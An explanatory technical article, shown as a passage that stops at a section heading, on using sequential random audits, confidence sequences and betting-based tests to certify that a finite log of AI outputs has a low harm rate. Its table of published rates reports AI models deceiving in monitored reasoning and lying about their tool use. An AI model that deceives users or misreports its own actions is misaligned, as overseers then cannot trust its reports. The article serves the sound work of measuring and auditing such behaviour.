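# Certifying the rate of harmful outputs in a finite AI log with sequential random audits

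## Sampling a log of AI outputs, and the audits that suggest how

Companies that run AI systems keep logs of their outputs, and eventually someone asks how many of those outputs are harmful. Suppose a provider has a closed log of N = 1,000,000 outputs, all the replies its chatbot gave in one month. The provider claims that fewer than 0.1% of them, or fewer than 1,000, break its written content policy. A reviewer must read an output carefully to decide whether it breaks the policy, and has time to read only a few thousand.

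In a sequential random audit, the reviewer reads outputs in random order, updates a calculation after each one, and stops once the evidence for the provider's claim is strong enough. Unlike a spot check, this procedure guarantees that if the claim is false, the chance of ever certifying it stays below a limit the auditor chose beforehand. Election officials in California first used such audits in 2008, and statisticians later adapted them to company accounts.

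The figures in the example are realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic, with rates from roughly 1 to 100 per 100,000 turns. The example's rate of 0.1% is at the top of that range. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that even with about 1.3 million conversations, the company's approach cannot measure rates below about one message in 200,000. These rates are estimates, and outsiders generally cannot see the logs they come from, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, so a provider who wants strangers to rely on such a figure needs stronger evidence.

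### Drawing from a fixed list

The log does not change during the review. Each output either breaks the policy or does not, so the harm rate θ, the share of harmful outputs in the whole log, is a fixed but unknown number. Only the order in which the reviewer reads the outputs is random. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) uses this setup, with N fixed objects read in random order and no assumption about how they were produced. This is an advantage with AI outputs, which follow no convenient distribution and arrive in clumps. For example, one persistent user can provoke the same bad reply two hundred times in an afternoon. Reading in random order breaks up any such clumps.

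Suppose the provider's claim is false by the narrowest margin, so that the log contains exactly 1,000 harmful outputs. A reviewer who draws 3,000 outputs at random will find three harmful ones on average, and will find none with probability about 5%. A sample of 3,000 with no harmful outputs is therefore fairly strong evidence that the log contains fewer than 1,000, and stronger evidence against any higher number. The strength of this evidence hardly depends on the fraction of the log sampled, which here is 0.3%. A sample of 3,000 from a log of 100 million outputs with the same harm rate would be clean about as often. The evidence does depend on random selection. If the provider had picked the 3,000 outputs, or the reviewer had taken the first 3,000 of the month, a clean result would support no conclusion about the other 997,000.

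The reviewer samples without replacement, drawing each new output at random from those still unread, and so never reads the same one twice. On a large log this helps very little at first. Drawing 3,000 times from a million outputs with replacement would produce only four or five repeats on average, and in one of the interval formulas that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas derive, sampling without replacement improves precision at that point by about 0.15%. By the time the reviewer has read half the log, the same formula gives an interval 28% narrower than its with-replacement counterpart.

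The better reason to sample this way is that an audit that cannot reach a conclusion early can always continue until the answer is known. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas illustrate this with an urn of 1,000 balls, 650 green and 350 red. In the run they plot, 61 draws are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that green outnumbers red, and no uncertainty remains after all 1,000.

### The problem of repeated looks

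The guarantee of an ordinary 95% confidence interval applies to a single interval computed from a sample whose size was fixed in advance. If many auditors each drew such a sample and computed one interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In practice, the provider usually checks the tally every evening and is tempted to stop as soon as the results look good.

Suppose the provider audits the earlier log with exactly 1,000 harmful outputs, which should fail. It computes an ordinary 95% upper bound on the harm rate after every review and plans to stop as soon as the bound drops below 0.1%. It can first stop at about 3,000 reviews if it has found no harmful outputs, which is the 5% chance from before. If it has found one by then, it keeps reviewing, and can stop at about 4,750 reviews if the total is still one, or at about 6,300 if the total is two. Each of these checks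 alone has about a 5% chance of wrongly passing the log, but the provider gets to make all of them. The chance that the log passes at some point is therefore about 8% by 5,000 reviews and 12% by 10,000, even though the provider acts honestly and computes every bound correctly.

Medical statisticians met the problem early, because doctors running a trial also want to look at the results as they come in. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe McPherson's two-page note to clinicians, which explained that ten unadjusted tests on accumulating data raise a nominal 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. McPherson's remedy was a stricter threshold at each look, 1.07% instead of 5% for ten looks. That works if the investigators fix the number of looks in advance, as McPherson said they should. It suits a log audit less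 well, since the reviewer may look at the results after every output, and the decision to pay for another week of reading may depend on what the reviewer has found so far.

A confidence sequence suits an audit that the provider can stop at any time. It is a series of intervals, one after each review, that all contain the true value with probability at least 1−α, where α is a small number such as 5%. Because the guarantee covers all the intervals at once, it holds whenever the provider stops, for whatever reason. Statisticians call such a guarantee anytime-valid. Most accounts credit the idea to Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins in 1967, though *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence* (2025) also names Paulson.

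Confidence sequences then remained a specialist subject for several decades, until online experiments gave many companies a reason to watch data continuously. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, simulated 10,000 such experiments. With ordinary intervals, the share of experiments in which the interval had missed the true value at least once kept rising as monitoring continued, while with confidence sequences it stayed within the stated 5%. Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals, but Howard and colleagues found that theirs could stay within twice the width over a very wide range of sample sizes. Halving an interval's width takes roughly four times the data, so the extra width matters, but it allows the analyst to stop at any time.

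### Risk-limiting audits of elections

An election audit checks the reported outcome, such as a machine count that has Alice ahead of Bob. A full hand count of the paper ballots would settle who won, but it is expensive. A risk-limiting audit starts by hand-counting a random sample and stops early only if the sample gives strong evidence that Alice won. Otherwise, officials count every ballot, and the full count replaces the reported outcome if the two differ. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit leaves a wrong outcome uncorrected. The audit can't overturn a correct outcome, because only a full count can change the result. These guarantees depend on a trustworthy paper record.

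Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, introduced the method in 2008, and officials in three California counties tried it in four contests that year. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) describes those pilots and explains why the audits required by existing law were no substitute. Most state laws required officials to hand-count a fixed share of the ballots (1% of precincts, in California) and then stop, with no rule for deciding whether the evidence was strong enough. Researchers mostly asked how large a sample must be to catch at least one error if the outcome is wrong. But people and machines will always read a few hand-marked ballots differently, so any audit of reasonable size finds errors, and answering that question leaves officials with no rule for what to do next.

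An AI log would have the same problem. A log with 500 harmful outputs in a million easily meets the provider's claim, but a random sample of 3,000 from it will contain at least one harmful output 78% of the time. An auditor who passed the log only if the sample contained none would therefore usually fail an honest provider. Hall and colleagues propose a better test, which is whether the audit would very probably have found more error than it did if the outcome were wrong.

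They also judged the 2009 methods too complex for routine use on a large scale. By 2022, fifteen US states had laws authorising or requiring risk-limiting audits, according to *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022). A simplification helped make these audits more practical. Statisticians had been building separate tests for different kinds of election, but *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, or SHANGRLA (Stark, 2020), showed that most kinds can be audited by testing whether the average of a list of numbers is above one half.

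The reduction gives each ballot a score. In a contest between Alice and Bob, a ballot for Alice scores 1, a ballot for Bob scores 0, and a blank or spoiled ballot scores 1/2. The average score exceeds one half exactly when Alice has more votes than Bob. For example, with 480 ballots for Alice, 430 for Bob and 90 invalid, the average is (480 + 45)/1,000 = 0.525. If Alice needs two thirds of the valid votes, only the score for an Alice ballot changes, to 3/4, and the threshold stays at one half.

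A contest with three winners and four losers takes twelve lists, one for each pairing of a winner with a loser, and officials stop early only if the sample confirms all twelve. Running twelve tests requires no correction, because if the outcome is wrong, at least one of the twelve statements is false, and the audit fails only if the sample wrongly confirms that one. In instant-runoff voting, the conditions tested guarantee that the reported winner won, but a rightful winner may not meet them all, so the audit may count more ballots than necessary. San Francisco piloted the method on an instant-runoff contest in 2019.

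The audit still needs a test for the average of a finite list of bounded numbers, read in random order, that stays valid however often anyone checks the results. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) builds one from confidence sequences, which give an updated interval for the average as sampling proceeds. The auditor certifies the reported outcome as soon as the whole interval lies on the side of one half that supports it. If the outcome is wrong, the true average lies on the other side, so the auditor can certify only when the interval excludes the true average. The chance that this ever happens is at most α. The guarantee still holds if the auditor keeps sampling after that point, or stops sampling and orders a full count.

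### From ballots and invoices to AI outputs

Auditors of company accounts had faced much the same problem with money in place of votes. Most entries are right or nearly so, a few may be badly wrong, and the large entries matter most. These auditors used dollar-unit sampling, described in the course notes *Dollar-unit sampling and "taint"*, which picks each entry with probability proportional to its reported value. A $10,000 invoice is therefore a hundred times as likely to be picked as a $100 one. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines this approach with the one from election audits. The auditor draws transactions without repeats, optionally weighted by value, and computes a confidence sequence for the share of the company's total reported money that is misstated. The method can also use an AI system's guesses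 about which entries are wrong, without relying on those guesses being accurate.

An AI log can be audited in the same way, at least in theory. If each harmless output scores 1 and each harmful one scores 0, the provider's claim is that the average of a million scores exceeds 0.999. The threshold of one half is only a convention, since rescaling the scores changes it. The tolerance, θ0, is the harm rate below which the auditor will certify the log, here 0.1%. The risk limit, α, is the greatest allowed probability of certifying a log whose harm rate is at or above the tolerance. This differs from the chance that a certified log is bad, which also depends on how many bad logs come up for audit, a number the audit doesn't measure.

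*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a sequential test for catching an AI provider that misreports how many tokens (the word fragments by which it bills) a reply contains. The auditor sends randomly chosen prompts and tracks a running score, called a wealth process, that is unlikely ever to grow large if the provider is honest. But this auditor sends new queries to a live service and checks a token count. It remains a separate question whether the guarantee carries over to a closed log of AI outputs, where harm may be a one-in-a-thousand event and some outputs matter more than others, and how many reviews that would take.

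Reviewer error is a harder problem. A full hand count of ballots is correct by definition, because the law generally treats it as the true result, but no review of AI outputs has that status. The labels behind OpenAI's figures come from AI graders, and Williams and colleagues say their measurement procedures "have been validated but may be imperfect". Human reviewers also miss things. Reviewers who overlook half of all harmful outputs will flag about 1,000 in a log that contains 2,000, even if they read all one million outputs. This raises the question of what a certificate from such an audit still guarantees.

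## What exactly is certified: outputs, weights and harm labels

The audit certifies a statement about one number, the harm rate of the log. For outputs numbered from 1 to N, that number is

θ = Σ w_i h_i = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + … + w_Nh_N.

Here h_i is the harm label of output i, the value that a correct reading of the written policy would give it. The simplest policy has two labels, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. A graded policy also allows values in between, such as 0.2 for a minor breach. The weight w_i is output i's share of the total, so the weights add up to 1. If all outputs count equally, each weight is 1/N and θ is the share of outputs that are harmful. A reviewer's verdict may differ from the correct label, but for now we assume they are the same.

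The formula comes from accounting. Shekhar and colleagues start with N transactions and their reported values. The misstated fraction of a transaction is the gap between its reported and true values, divided by the reported value, so an invoice booked at $1,000 but really worth $900 has a misstated fraction of 0.1. Multiplying each fraction by the transaction's share of all reported money, and adding up, gives the share of the money that is misstated. Each term has a counterpart in the log:

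| In the accounts | In the log |
|---|---|
| Transaction | Output i |
| Its share of all reported money | Weight w_i |
| Its misstated fraction | Harm label or severity h_i |
| Misstated share of all reported money | Harm rate θ |
| An AI system's guess at the misstated fraction | Classifier score |

A company's ledger records an amount for every transaction, but an AI output has no price, so the provider has to choose the weights. The provider also has to choose the top of the severity scale. Shekhar and colleagues can assume that a misstated fraction is at most 1, because a company can't lose more on a sale than it booked, but harm has no such natural maximum. If the worst harm on the provider's scale is a mass poisoning, an insult will score close to zero, and thousands of insults will barely change θ.

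The auditor needs to know every weight before the first draw. The number of people who saw a reply can therefore serve as a weight, but the amount of harm in it can't, because only a review reveals that. Severity belongs in h. A provider can still give more weight to high-stakes outputs if it identifies them from something already on record, such as the topic of the question. (Unequal weights also call for a different test from equal ones.)

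### Eight harm rates from one small log

Suppose a shop's AI assistant answers customers on a public help forum. In one week, four customers open ten threads and the assistant writes 50 replies, which receive 2,000 views in total. Two replies are harmful. One recommends mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner. This reply has severity 1, and ten people see it. The other reply insults the customer. It has severity 0.2, and 290 people see it. Both go to the same customer, in different threads. The assistant also makes 200 tool calls, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, and one of them refunds the wrong person. Ten of the 50 replies, including the one about bleach, answer questions about product safety.

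The shop's tolerance is 5%.

| Unit, weight and label | Calculation | Harm rate | Below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies, equal weights | 2/50 | 4% | Yes |
| Threads with any harmful reply | 2/10 | 20% | No |
| Customers who received any harmful reply | 1/4 | 25% | No |
| Tool calls | 1/200 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Replies, weighted by views | 300/2,000 | 15% | No |
| Replies, safety questions counting five times | 6/90 | 6.7% | No |
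| Replies, equal weights, severity labels | 1.2/50 | 2.4% | Yes |
| Replies, weighted by views, severity labels | 68/2,000 | 3.4% | Yes |

The same week passes on four of the eight figures and fails on the rest, though all eight are correct. The first measures how often the assistant misbehaves, while the third measures how many customers it mistreated. The mistaken refund counts only in the tool-call row, because the accompanying reply was a polite "Done!". That row also has a weakness as a measure of safety, because agents take many small steps and a developer could nearly halve the rate by splitting each harmless lookup into two calls.

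Counting in larger units can lower the harm rate. If one user provokes 200 harmful replies in a log of a million replies to 100,000 users, and no other reply is harmful, the harm rate is 0.02% by reply and 0.001% by user.

The choice of unit also matters in real data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of the users active in a given week but only 0.01% of messages, so a tolerance of 0.05% would be met by message but not by user. The unit can also reverse a comparison between models. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, o3 does slightly better than GPT-4o by claim (12.7% incorrect against 12.9%) but worse by response (22.0% with at least one major incorrect claim against 20.6%). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that on conversations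 users had flagged for errors, the new model made more claims per response, and its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often.

A provider who could choose the unit, the weights, the labelling rule and the tolerance after seeing the results would often find a combination that passes, so all four must be written down before the first draw.

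### Why the audit needs an upper limit

Shekhar and colleagues define two kinds of financial audit. In an external audit, an outsider tests a claim about the accounts as the company submitted them, for example that at most 5% of the money is misstated. In a friendly audit, an in-house auditor corrects each wrong entry on finding it, to reduce the misstatement that remains. Most of the paper is about friendly audits. The auditor stops when the confidence sequence gives an interval no wider than a chosen ε, which is 5 percentage points in most of the experiments.

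Correcting a ledger entry makes the ledger right. A provider that finds a harmful reply can delete it or warn the user, but the user has already read it, and its harm label stays at 1. Suppose a log of a million outputs contains 1,200 harmful ones and the tolerance is 0.1%, or 1,000. If outputs stopped counting once reviewers found them, the provider could keep reading until it had found 201, after roughly 167,500 reviews, and truthfully report that only 999 remained. Its users would still have received all 1,200. (For outputs that nobody has received yet, such as a batch of drafts awaiting publication, a correcting audit would make sense.)

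An interval can satisfy the width rule without showing that the harm rate is acceptably low. An interval from 0.20% to 0.25% is very narrow, but it is strong evidence that the log fails a tolerance of 0.1%. An interval from 0 to 5% satisfies the 5-point rule, but it is useless for certifying a harm whose true rate is 0.01%, because it includes rates up to 500 times as high. About 60 reviews with no harmful outputs are enough to produce such an interval. Even if the harm rate were 1%, 100 times as high, 60 reviews would find no harmful outputs more than half the time.

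The width rule can fail in accounting too. Shekhar and colleagues argue that once the interval is no wider than ε, the misstatement left in the books must also be at most ε. That follows if the lower end of the interval is no higher than the misstatement already found, but in a large ledger the lower end is usually higher. In a ledger of a million entries of equal value, 30% of them entirely false, the interval after 5,000 reviews might run from 28% to 32%, which is narrow enough to stop. The auditor would have corrected about 1,500 entries by then, so nearly 30% of the money would still be misstated.

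A log audit therefore needs the external version, with a rule about the level of θ. After each review, the auditor computes an upper limit, a rate that the evidence rules out along with every higher rate. The auditor certifies the log once this limit is at or below θ0, and the risk limit α caps the chance of certifying wrongly. Certification doesn't use the lower end of the interval, but that end can show the provider that further reviews would waste money. For instance, the log is certain to fail once the weights of the harmful outputs already found add up to θ0.

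### Rates that AI companies have published

A sensible tolerance depends partly on how often harm happens in practice, and AI companies have started to publish such rates from real traffic. One of the most detailed accounts, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for distorting beliefs, such as confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In 0.048% (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%), there were signs that a user's picture of reality had actually become distorted.

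That interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes the model's labels are correct. When Sharma and colleagues compared the labels with human ones, over 95% were within one severity level. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a severe conversation that the model rates as moderate meets it but is left out of the severe count.

OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations measure signs of distress in users, not harmful outputs, so they include a person in crisis who receives an excellent reply. OpenAI also reports that a model update cut the replies falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%, but without a starting rate this doesn't give a value for θ. In its automated test on difficult mental health conversations, 8% of replies failed, but OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong. Multiplying that 8% by the 0.01% of messages with signs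 of psychosis or mania therefore wouldn't give a reliable estimate of θ.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives the share of outputs from the previous model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, that complied with each policy. For harassment, the share was 99.9441%, which implies a harm rate of about 0.056%. This rate covers what the model wrote before OpenAI's other safeguards could block it, and OpenAI expects the rate in actual use to be lower. A log for audit must therefore specify whether an "output" is what the model generated or what the user received.

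Deception rates are harder to compare. AEI, an American think tank, cites OpenAI's GPT-5 system card as reporting that a monitor reading the models' reasoning found deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5-thinking's. Williams and colleagues split deception into narrower categories and found much lower rates for each in GPT-5.4 traffic. For example, they found lying about tools in 0.207% of turns.

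| Source | Behaviour | Rate and unit | Labeller | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Signs of psychosis or mania in users | 0.07% of weekly users; 0.01% of messages | OpenAI's detection system | None |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | Claude models, checked against people | 95%, for sampling error |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Harassment by GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.056% of outputs | Automatic labels | None |
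| Williams and colleagues | Lying about tools by GPT-5.4 | 0.207% of turns | GPT-5 grader | Standard errors, in charts only |
| AEI, citing OpenAI | Deceptive reasoning by o3 | 4.8% of responses | AI monitor | None quoted |

AI systems produced most or all of the labels behind each of these rates. The rates are also hard to rank because their units range from a turn or a conversation to a week of one person's use.

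### This log, next month's log and the model

A random sample supports a claim about the log it came from, as long as the log is complete. The audit doesn't test the further assumptions behind claims that providers will often want to make, for example that next month's harm rate will also be low or that the model is safe.

Next month's rate depends on next month's users and on whatever the provider changes in the meantime. Williams and colleagues tested how well the rate from one deployment predicts the rate in the next. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of 20 categories. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 turns. If the tolerance for that behaviour were 0.1%, a log with the GPT-5.2 rate would qualify for a certificate, but one with the GPT-5.4 rate would be at about twice the tolerance. Rates typically varied more during a deployment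 than they changed from one deployment to the next, although OpenAI was also updating the models' instructions during deployments, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

A change in what people ask about can have the same effect. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. If a tenth of all traffic moved from software to relationships and lifestyle, the overall rate would rise by at least about 0.7 percentage points with no change in the model.

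A forecast can try to allow for such changes, but it is a different kind of evidence. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI had it write new replies in recent conversations and predicted from these that it would break the harassment policy in about 47 of every 100,000 outputs. Williams and colleagues later measured 63 per 100,000 turns in real traffic. The forecast would have met a tolerance of 50 per 100,000, but the rate in real traffic would have exceeded it. The GPT-5.5 card forecasts potential harassment violations in about 56 of every 100,000 turns and states that such estimates sometimes have significant biases.

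Claims about the model itself raise a further difficulty, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random and the same prompt may lead to a harmful reply on one occasion and a harmless one on another. The model's propensity for harm on a given prompt is the chance that its reply will be harmful. Suppose a million prompts each carry a chance of exactly 0.1%. The log will usually contain 1,000 harmful outputs, give or take about 60, and about half of all such logs will fall below a tolerance of 0.1%. A certificate for one of those logs would be correct, because θ describes the replies that the model actually gave. The risk limit accounts for chance in the auditor's sampling but not in the model's replies.

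In *Bounded Loops*, a September paper about checking the work of AI agents, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) average such underlying chances over the recorded attempts. They point out that even this average describes only those attempts, and that predicting future ones requires a further assumption about what they will be like.

The rate of harmful outputs depends heavily on the prompts. On prompts that OpenAI selected for their difficulty, GPT-5.4 broke the harassment policy 21% of the time, about 450 times the rate OpenAI forecast for ordinary traffic. A model's harassment rate therefore means little without a description of the prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports scores on deliberately hard prompts and cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

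The difference between a log and the model that produced it is clearest for rare catastrophic failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. About nine in ten logs of a million conversations would contain no such failure. An auditor who read every output in one of those logs would be right to certify that its rate of this failure is zero, although the model would still fail in the same way if a later conversation triggered it.

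## The test for equally weighted outputs

The provider claims that the harm rate θ, which here counts every output equally, is below θ0. To certify the log, the auditor tests the opposite hypothesis, that θ is at least θ0. The test works like a betting game in which an imaginary bettor starts with $1 and, before the reviewer reads each output, bets that it will be harmless. The odds are fair if the harm rate is exactly θ0 and are against the bettor if it is higher. If the bettor turns $1 into $20, either the bettor has been very lucky or the harm rate is below θ0. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2021) develops this idea into a general method for estimating averages, which assumes only that every label in the log lies between 0 and 1.

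### The rules of the bet

Let X_t be the harm label of the t-th output the reviewer reads. If the log contains exactly Nθ0 harm in total, the average harm among the outputs still unread just before that draw is

μ_t = (Nθ0 − harm found so far) / (N − t + 1).

With a million outputs and a tolerance of 0.1%, μ_1 is 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1%. After 3,000 reviews with no harm found, all 1,000 harmful outputs would have to be among the remaining 997,000, so μ_t rises to 0.1003%. Each harmful output the reviewer finds lowers μ_t slightly.

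The bettor then chooses a stake λ_t, and the review multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + λ_t(μ_t − X_t).

A harmless output (X_t = 0) multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ_tμ_t, a small gain, while a harmful one (X_t = 1) multiplies it by 1 − λ_t(1 − μ_t), which can be a large loss. In the example, at a stake of 0.8, a harmless output increases the wealth by 0.08% and a harmful one reduces it by about 80%.

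The bettor may not go into debt, so the multiplier must never be negative. The multiplier is smallest when X_t = 1, so the stake λ_t can be at most 1/(1 − μ_t), or about 1.001 in the example. The stake must also be at least zero, because a negative stake would be a bet that the output is harmful. Within those limits, the bettor may use everything the reviewer has found so far to change the stake at every draw, but must choose each stake before the reviewer reads that draw's output.

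If the harm rate is θ0 or more, the unread outputs contain total harm of at least Nθ0 minus the harm found so far. The next output is a random draw from them, so the expected value of X_t is at least μ_t. The expected value of μ_t − X_t is then zero or negative, and so is the expected gain at any permitted stake. This holds at every draw, whatever happened before, so timing can't make the expected gain positive.

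A log is certain to fail once the harm found reaches Nθ0. The auditor can also certify a log by counting, without a bet, if so few outputs remain unread that the total harm would stay below Nθ0 even if all of them were harmful.

### Why $20 is enough

These rules meet the conditions of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If wealth starts at $1, never becomes negative and can't be expected to grow, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. For α = 5%, the threshold is $20.

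To see why the chance of reaching $20 is at most 5%, suppose the bettor quits on first reaching $20 and otherwise plays until the log runs out. The bettor's expected final wealth is still at most $1, since no bet was favourable. Because the bettor can't end in debt, a chance above 5% of reaching $20 would make the expected final wealth more than 5% × $20 = $1, which contradicts that limit. The argument depends on the ban on debt, because a gambler with unlimited credit could double the bet after every loss and almost always reach $20 in the end.

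The auditor therefore certifies the log once the wealth reaches 1/α. The inequality covers every draw at once, so the test is anytime-valid. If the auditor keeps sampling after certification and the wealth later falls to $8, the procedure's chance of error is still at most 5%, though sampling every remaining output could reveal that this certification was wrong.

### A run of harmless outputs

If every output so far has been harmless and every stake was the largest allowed, each review has multiplied the wealth by 1/(1 − μ_t). Since 1 − μ_t is the chance of drawing a harmless output from a log with exactly Nθ0 harmful ones, the product of these chances is the probability of finding no harm in t draws. It is a hypergeometric probability, the kind that applies to draws without replacement, and the wealth is 1 divided by it:

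wealth after t harmless outputs = 1 / P(no harm in t draws, if the log contains Nθ0 harmful outputs).

The wealth reaches $20 when this probability falls to 5%. With 1,000 harmful outputs in a million, that takes 2,990 clean reviews. This agrees with the earlier figure that about 5% of samples of 3,000 from such a log contain no harmful output. No valid test at this risk limit could certify the log sooner, because stopping after fewer clean reviews would wrongly pass more than 5% of logs at the tolerance.

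A bettor who makes the largest stake loses everything on the first harmful output, because the multiplier is then zero, and no later run of harmless outputs can win the money back. Even if the log is good, with only 200 harmful outputs in a million (a fifth of the tolerance), the reviewer has about a 45% chance of finding at least one of them within 2,990 reviews.

Stark shows that choosing the stake to maximise expected wealth leads to this trap. Whenever the true rate is below the tolerance, a larger stake gives a larger expected wealth after the next review, so the best choice is always the maximum stake. A better goal is to maximise the average growth in the logarithm of wealth, under which ruin is infinitely bad. Gamblers call this the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly.

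For a true rate of 0.02% and a tolerance of 0.1%, the best constant stake is about 0.8. Each harmless output then adds about 0.00080 to the logarithm of wealth, and each harmful one subtracts about 1.61. The average gain per review is

0.9998 × 0.00080 − 0.0002 × 1.61 ≈ 0.00048.

Reaching $20 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.00, so the audit takes about 6,300 reviews on average. The table compares other stakes. Its averages leave out the small benefit of sampling without replacement.

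| Constant stake λ | Reviews if no harm is found | Wealth left after one harmful output | Average reviews at a true rate of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,980 | 50% | 8,300 |
| 0.8 | 3,740 | 20% | 6,300 |
| 0.95 | 3,150 | 5% | 8,500 |
| Largest allowed | 2,990 | None | Ruined in 45% of audits |

At a stake of 0.8, about 47% of audits of this log find no harmful outputs and stop after 3,740 reviews. One harmful output delays the certificate to about 5,740 reviews, and two delay it to about 7,740. The bettor can always make up each loss with roughly 2,000 more harmless outputs.

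The same bet works for severity labels between 0 and 1, because the argument about expected gains uses only the average label. A bettor with a stake of 0.8 loses about 16% of their wealth on an output of severity 0.2. Only the formula for a clean run at the largest stake requires labels to be exactly 0 or 1.

### Choosing the stake from an estimate

The best stake depends on the true harm rate, which nobody knows before the audit. A wrong guess can't invalidate the guarantee, but it can waste many reviews. Suppose the bettor stakes 0.8, expecting a rate of 0.02%, when the true rate is 0.06%. The log still qualifies for a certificate, but harmful outputs turn up often enough to shrink the bettor's wealth on average. A bettor who knew the rate would stake about 0.4 and need roughly 30,000 reviews.

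ALPHA, Stark's election-audit method, handles this by estimating the rate as the audit proceeds. Stark's formulas test whether an average is too low, so they have to be reversed to test whether the harm rate is too high. Let p_t be an estimate of the harm rate among the unread outputs, made before the t-th draw and kept below μ_t. A harmless output then multiplies the wealth by (1 − p_t)/(1 − μ_t), and a harmful one by p_t/μ_t. Each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the estimate is right divided by its probability if the log is exactly at the tolerance.

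This is the same bet in different terms. Choosing the estimate p_t is equivalent to choosing the stake

λ_t = (μ_t − p_t) / (μ_t(1 − μ_t)).

The stake is largest when the estimate is zero and falls to zero when the estimate equals μ_t. For p_t = 0.02% and μ_t = 0.1%, the stake is 0.8, which is why 0.8 was best in the example. Many people will find it easier to estimate the harm rate than to choose a stake directly.

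Stark's suggested estimate mixes a starting guess p_0 with the results so far, as if the guess came from d earlier reviews:

p_t = (d × p_0 + harm found so far) / (d + t − 1).

With p_0 = 0.02% and d = 5,000, the guess counts as 5,000 imaginary reviews that found one harmful output. An audit that finds no harmful outputs then takes about 3,520 reviews, and finding one raises this to about 6,200.

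Election audits can use a small d so that the estimate adapts quickly, but a small d works badly when harm is rare. With d = 100, the estimate falls to 0.003% after 499 harmless outputs, and the stake is close to the maximum. If the next output is harmful, the bettor loses about 97% of the wealth. The estimate then jumps to 0.17%, above the tolerance, so the bettor can hardly bet for about the next 400 reviews. With d = 5,000, the bettor loses 82% of the wealth on the same harmful output and the estimate is then 0.036%, so betting continues.

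Adapting matters most when the starting guess is poor. Stark compares ALPHA with BRAVO, an older election audit that bases every bet on the reported vote shares. When those shares are wrong but the reported winner did win, ALPHA's sample can be five orders of magnitude smaller than BRAVO's in some of the examples.

A bettor can also divide the initial $1 among several stakes. The total is still a valid wealth process, because no part of it can be expected to grow. With 50 cents on the largest stake and 50 cents on 0.8, a clean run reaches $20 after about 3,265 reviews. One harmful output wipes out the first half, and the second half must then reach $20 alone, which takes about 6,600 reviews instead of the 5,740 needed with the whole $1 on 0.8. Waudby-Smith and colleagues divide the money among a whole grid of stakes. The division must be fixed in advance. Running several schemes on the same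 reviews and reporting the one that did best would be invalid, because the bet would be chosen after the results were known.

### From one test to a confidence sequence

The auditor can run the same game against any other rate. To test a candidate rate m, the auditor replaces θ0 with m in the formula for μ_t and starts a separate game with its own $1. The candidate is excluded once the bettor's wealth in that game reaches 1/α. The true rate is one of the candidates, and the chance that wealth in its game ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the rates not yet excluded form a confidence sequence. The other games don't add to the chance of error, because excluding a false rate is correct.

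If every bettor bets only on harmless outputs, the games give an upper limit on the harm rate. With the largest stakes, the limit is about 0.3% after 1,000 clean reviews, 0.1% after 2,990 and 0.03% after 10,000. The limit reaches θ0 exactly when the bettor in the game against θ0 reaches $20, so the auditor can track whichever is easier to explain.

A lower limit needs a second bettor who bets on harmful outputs, with the multiplier 1 + λ_t(X_t − m_t), where m_t is the candidate's version of μ_t and the stake λ_t is at most 1/m_t. To get both limits at once, the two bettors split the $1 and start with 50 cents each. The first bettor must then multiply its money roughly 40-fold for certification, instead of 20-fold. This raises the length of a clean run from 2,990 reviews to about 3,680, so the one-sided test is better for a provider who needs only a certificate.

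The printed algorithm in the paper by Waudby-Smith and colleagues reverses the condition for certification, so software based on the paper should follow its theorem instead. Taken literally, the algorithm could certify a claim after the first ballot, when the interval still includes almost every possible value.

### What the alternatives buy

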